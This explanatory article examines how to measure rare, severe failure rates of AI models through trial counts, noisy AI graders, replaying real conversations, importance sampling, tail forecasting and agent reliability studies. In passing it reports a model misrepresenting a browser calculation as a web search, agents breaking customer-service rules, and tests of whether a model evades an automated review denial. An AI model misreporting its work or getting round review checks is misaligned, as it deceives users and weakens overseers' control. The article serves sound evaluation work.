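In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a denial from Auto-review. A test with no failures shows that the failure is uncommon, but the number of trials limits how low a failure rate the test can establish. A hospital or a bank might want evidence that a model makes its worst errors in fewer than 1 in 100,000 high-stakes cases. Getting that evidence takes far more testing than most published studies include.

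### How many clean trials are enough?

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 if the model fails once.

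Even a good model can fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in a million, a tenth of the allowed rate, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials.

The trials also have to be high-stakes cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so 300,000 random messages would include only about 150 such messages. Even if the model handled all 150 well, it could still be mishandling 2% of all such messages. Finding 300,000 of these messages by random sampling would require going through about 600 million messages.

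The bound applies only to cases like those in the test, and small differences can matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

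Rewording a request could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Llama had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the "best way to spread xenophobic attitudes". For the most dangerous of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, the chance was 28%. Testing each question only once, in one wording, can therefore miss most of the risk.

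### When the grader makes mistakes

Nobody can read 300,000 answers carefully, so developers usually have a language model grade them. Suppose the grader is wrong about 1% of good answers and 1% of bad ones, which would be excellent. On a million answers, it would report:

| | Model that fails 0.01% of the time | Model that never fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 99 | 0 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 9,999 | 10,000 |
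| Measured failure rate | 1.01% | 1.00% |

The measured rate is about a hundred times the true rate, and the two models look almost the same. Chance alone would typically change the number of wrong flags by about 100, which is as large as the difference between the two models.

If researchers know how often the grader errs, they can correct for it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both use a formula from 1978:

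$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false flag rate}}{\text{share of failures caught} - \text{false flag rate}}$$

With the figures above, this gives (1.0098% − 1%) / (99% − 1%), or 0.01%, which is the true failure rate. But if the grader's real false flag rate is 0.99% and the researchers think it is 1%, the corrected failure rate is slightly below zero. To know the false flag rate to within 0.01 percentage points, they would need to check almost 4 million good answers by hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the hand-checked set is small.

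Having people recheck only the flagged answers, about 10,000 in this example, is more practical. This removes most of the false flags if the reviewers agree on what counts as a failure, but clinicians often don't. Rechecking can't find the failures that the grader passed. There would be few of these if the grader misses only 1% of failures, but if the grader and the model have learned the same false claim about a drug, the grader will pass every wrong answer based on it.

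A benchmark's answer key can also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Dropping those tasks significantly raised agents' accuracy and made their confidence look better calibrated, because some correct work on them had been graded as failure.

### Hard test sets and monitoring

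Developers usually avoid the sampling problem by testing on cases they expect to go wrong, as OpenAI did with hard conversations about suicide. A better score on such a test set shows progress but not how often users will see a failure, and the new model may fail on cases the set leaves out.

A better score on a hard test set is weak evidence that users are seeing fewer failures. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of prohibited content after release had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's hard test sets correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven of the 13, about what chance would give. Hard test sets are still useful for severe failures too rare to turn up in a sample of ordinary traffic.

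The researchers' alternative was to take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply, have the new model write a replacement, and count the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this method got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases and that its predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The new model seldom mistook these conversations for tests. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic.

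This is clearly better than using hard test sets, but the estimates can be far off. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, for a minor kind of dishonesty in which the model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a web search. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the method did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed a lot. Another model graded the replies, so its grading errors affect the results.

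OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If 0.05% of messages involve suicidal thoughts and the model mishandles 1% of those, the failure rate across all messages is 1 in 200,000, which is right at that limit. A developer could get a better estimate by replaying only conversations that involve suicidal thoughts, but would need a detector to find them.

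Monitoring traffic after release has the same weakness. Suppose a monitor scans a million messages and reviewers confirm 50 of its flags as failures. To find out what it missed, they read 3,000 random messages that it didn't flag and find no failures. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of the unflagged messages could be failures, or about 1,000. The total could be anywhere from 50 to about 1,050, so the monitor may have caught nearly all the failures or only about 5% of them.

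### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

If a model's failures cluster in certain kinds of question, testing those kinds more often can save a lot of work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried this on school mathematics. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one error in 100,000. They turned nine problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered by majority vote over several attempts.

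The failures were heavily concentrated. In one problem, half of a juggler's balls are golf balls, and the fraction of those that are blue varies between versions. About 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came from versions where that fraction was 2/7.

The method starts by sampling all versions equally. It notes which names and numbers appear in the failures, samples those more often in the next round, and repeats this ten times. Counting the failures directly would now exaggerate the failure rate, so each one receives a smaller weight:

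$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{\text{sum of } P/Q \text{ over all failures}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

Here $P$ is the original chance of picking the version that failed, and $Q$ is its new chance. If the method picks a version 50 times as often as before, a failure on it counts as 1/50 of a failure. Every version still has some chance of being picked, so the method can also find failures in versions it doesn't favor.

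This method needed up to 156 times fewer samples than ordinary testing for an equally precise estimate, though in most cases the reduction was between 1 and 17 times. The reduction was usually larger when the model's answer was chosen by a vote over more attempts, because voting removes random errors and leaves the ones that recur. The estimates also distinguished between models that all looked nearly perfect. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

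Despite its title, the study never measured a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000. Kim and colleagues showed their method's precision mainly on models that fail roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of the time, or 10 to 100 times as often. For models with no failures on a template, they report an upper bound of 0.00053%, the same bound that a million ordinary trials without a failure would give at their stricter 99% confidence level. To save computation, they drew answers repeatedly from a stored set, so they could not observe any failure missing from that set.

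The method needs questions with a few adjustable parts and answers that a program can check. Questions about drug doses might suit it, since a developer could vary the drug, the patient's weight and the units. A conversation with a suicidal person has no such adjustable parts.

Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to a model's answers instead of its questions. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The ordinary estimates used 10,000 samples per question, so the match is little evidence that the method is accurate for much smaller risks. The method also requires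 access to the model's weights, which usually only the developer has.

Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest questions in a small test. In an Anthropic study, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated each question's probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer. They found that for the riskiest questions, $-\ln(-\ln p)$ rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 0.001% chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.01% chance. Extending the line gives about 0.06% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 0.3% for the riskiest in 100,000.

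When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear after release, but too rough to certify a model, because the true rate could easily be 1 in 10,000 when the forecast is 1 in 100,000. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, and they tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions.

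A developer could also test a model and its safeguard separately. Suppose 3,000 trials with no dangerous actions show that an agent attempts one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Suppose also that a check blocks all 300 dangerous actions it is tested on, which puts its miss rate below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives a rate of unblocked dangerous actions below 1 in 100,000 tasks, using 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. But the check has to work as well on this agent's own mistakes as on the 300 in the test. Collecting 300 of the agent's own mistakes, at one per 1,000 tasks, would take 300,000 tasks.

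### Equal error rates, unequal severity

Two models with the same error rate can make errors of very different severity, which would make the error rate a poor guide for a buyer. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, claims to show this with 21 open-weight models and 10,000 questions. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely made up). Wang then borrowed a formula that seismologists use to relate small earthquakes to large ones:

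$$\log_{10} N(\text{severity} \ge m) = a - b\,m$$

With $b = 1$, errors become a tenth as common with each extra point of severity. With $b = 0.5$, they become about a third as common, so a larger share of the model's errors are severe.

The scale measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it could do. An answer about a nonexistent book can score 4, while a tenfold error in a drug dose would probably score about 3. The scores are also unreliable. Agreement between pairs of judges was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect, and in a pilot with 100 answers, the judges counted about five times as many severe errors as a person did.

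Wang reports 85 pairs of models with similar error rates but clearly different values of $b$. That count relies on human scores for 186,521 answers, but the only large human study the paper describes covered 519 answers. With the AI judges' scores instead, the count is 31.

The main example doesn't support the claim either. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both err on 58.6% of questions, but $b$ is 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. The full results show that the fitting procedure used all of DeepSeek's errors but only those scoring 2.5 or more for Ministral, so the two slopes measure different things. In the paper's table of severe errors (those scoring 3 or more), DeepSeek has 4,261 per million questions and Ministral has 4,260. A claim that larger models have relatively more severe errors also depends on the cutoff, and the relationship reverses when the cutoff is fixed at 1.5 for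 every model.

A simpler analysis in the appendix, which counts severe errors directly, is more convincing. It finds statistically significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. The largest gap at similar accuracy is about 3.5-fold, well short of the tenfold difference Wang claims. Even that gap is uncertain because it involves two small models, and the second judge often failed to score small models' answers. Models with similar accuracy probably do differ in how often they make severe errors, and a twofold or threefold difference would matter to a buyer, but a buyer can't tell from this study which model is safer.

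Wang tried to predict how many severe errors a model would make on hard questions from its total number of errors on easy ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a model that makes few mistakes on easy questions will make few severe ones on hard questions.

### Has agents' reliability kept pace with their ability?

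Rabanser and colleagues distinguish four properties of an agent that a success rate combines or leaves out. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it can handle rephrased instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

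To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers ran each task five times and calculated $(2s-1)^2$, where $s$ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe, but consistent failures are much easier to find than occasional ones. If an agent deletes the wrong folder every time it gets a certain task, one trial reveals the problem, whereas finding a mistake it makes once in 1,000 runs could take thousands of trials.

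Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, reliability improved more slowly than ability. The overall reliability score, which excludes safety, rose moderately on customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA's more open-ended ones. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many still had trouble when an instruction was reworded.

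Safety improved more, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But there were only 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. An agent with no severe violations in any of them could still have a true rate above 2%, and repeated runs of the same task provide less evidence than runs of new tasks would.

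Other industries have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Aviation engineers therefore also analyze how each part can fail and what would follow. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to show that its account has no permission to delete the database, which an engineer can check directly.

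### What a buyer or regulator should ask to see

The most useful figure is the number of severe errors in high-stakes cases, reported with the number of cases tested. If a model makes no severe errors in 200 cases, its true rate could still be 1.5%, which a buyer couldn't work out from a claim of "100% safe". The seller should define severity by harm, give examples of each level, and report how often the grader was wrong when people checked it. The test should use the same instructions and safeguards as the product, because Claude's results in conversations about suicide changed greatly with the system prompt.

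Error counts mean little without coverage. Suppose two products each receive 10,000 high-stakes requests:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 38 |
| Severe errors per answer | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The seller of product A could truthfully say that it makes severe errors half as often as B. But A also leaves 4,500 more people without an answer. If more than about 1 in 160 of them come to equally serious harm as a result, A does more harm overall.

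If the product relies on a detector, the buyer needs its recall on high-stakes cases and its false alarm rate at the same threshold, because a seller can make either figure look good by changing the threshold. The buyer should also ask how the seller looked for missed cases, because reviewers who read only what the detector flagged can't measure recall. The false alarm rate should be measured on ordinary traffic, where high-stakes cases are rare and even a 1% rate can produce dozens of false alarms for each real case.

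A buyer can run some of these tests on its own past cases, but it can't see how the model behaves with everyone else. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. Public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, are a partial substitute. When OpenAI replayed chats from WildChat, its predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data.

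A regulator could ask companies to let an independent reviewer grade a random sample of real high-stakes conversations, with identifying details removed. It could also require companies to publish predicted failure rates before a release and measured rates afterward. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-5.4. It finalized its predictions before looking at the results, although it had updated the method after the model's release.
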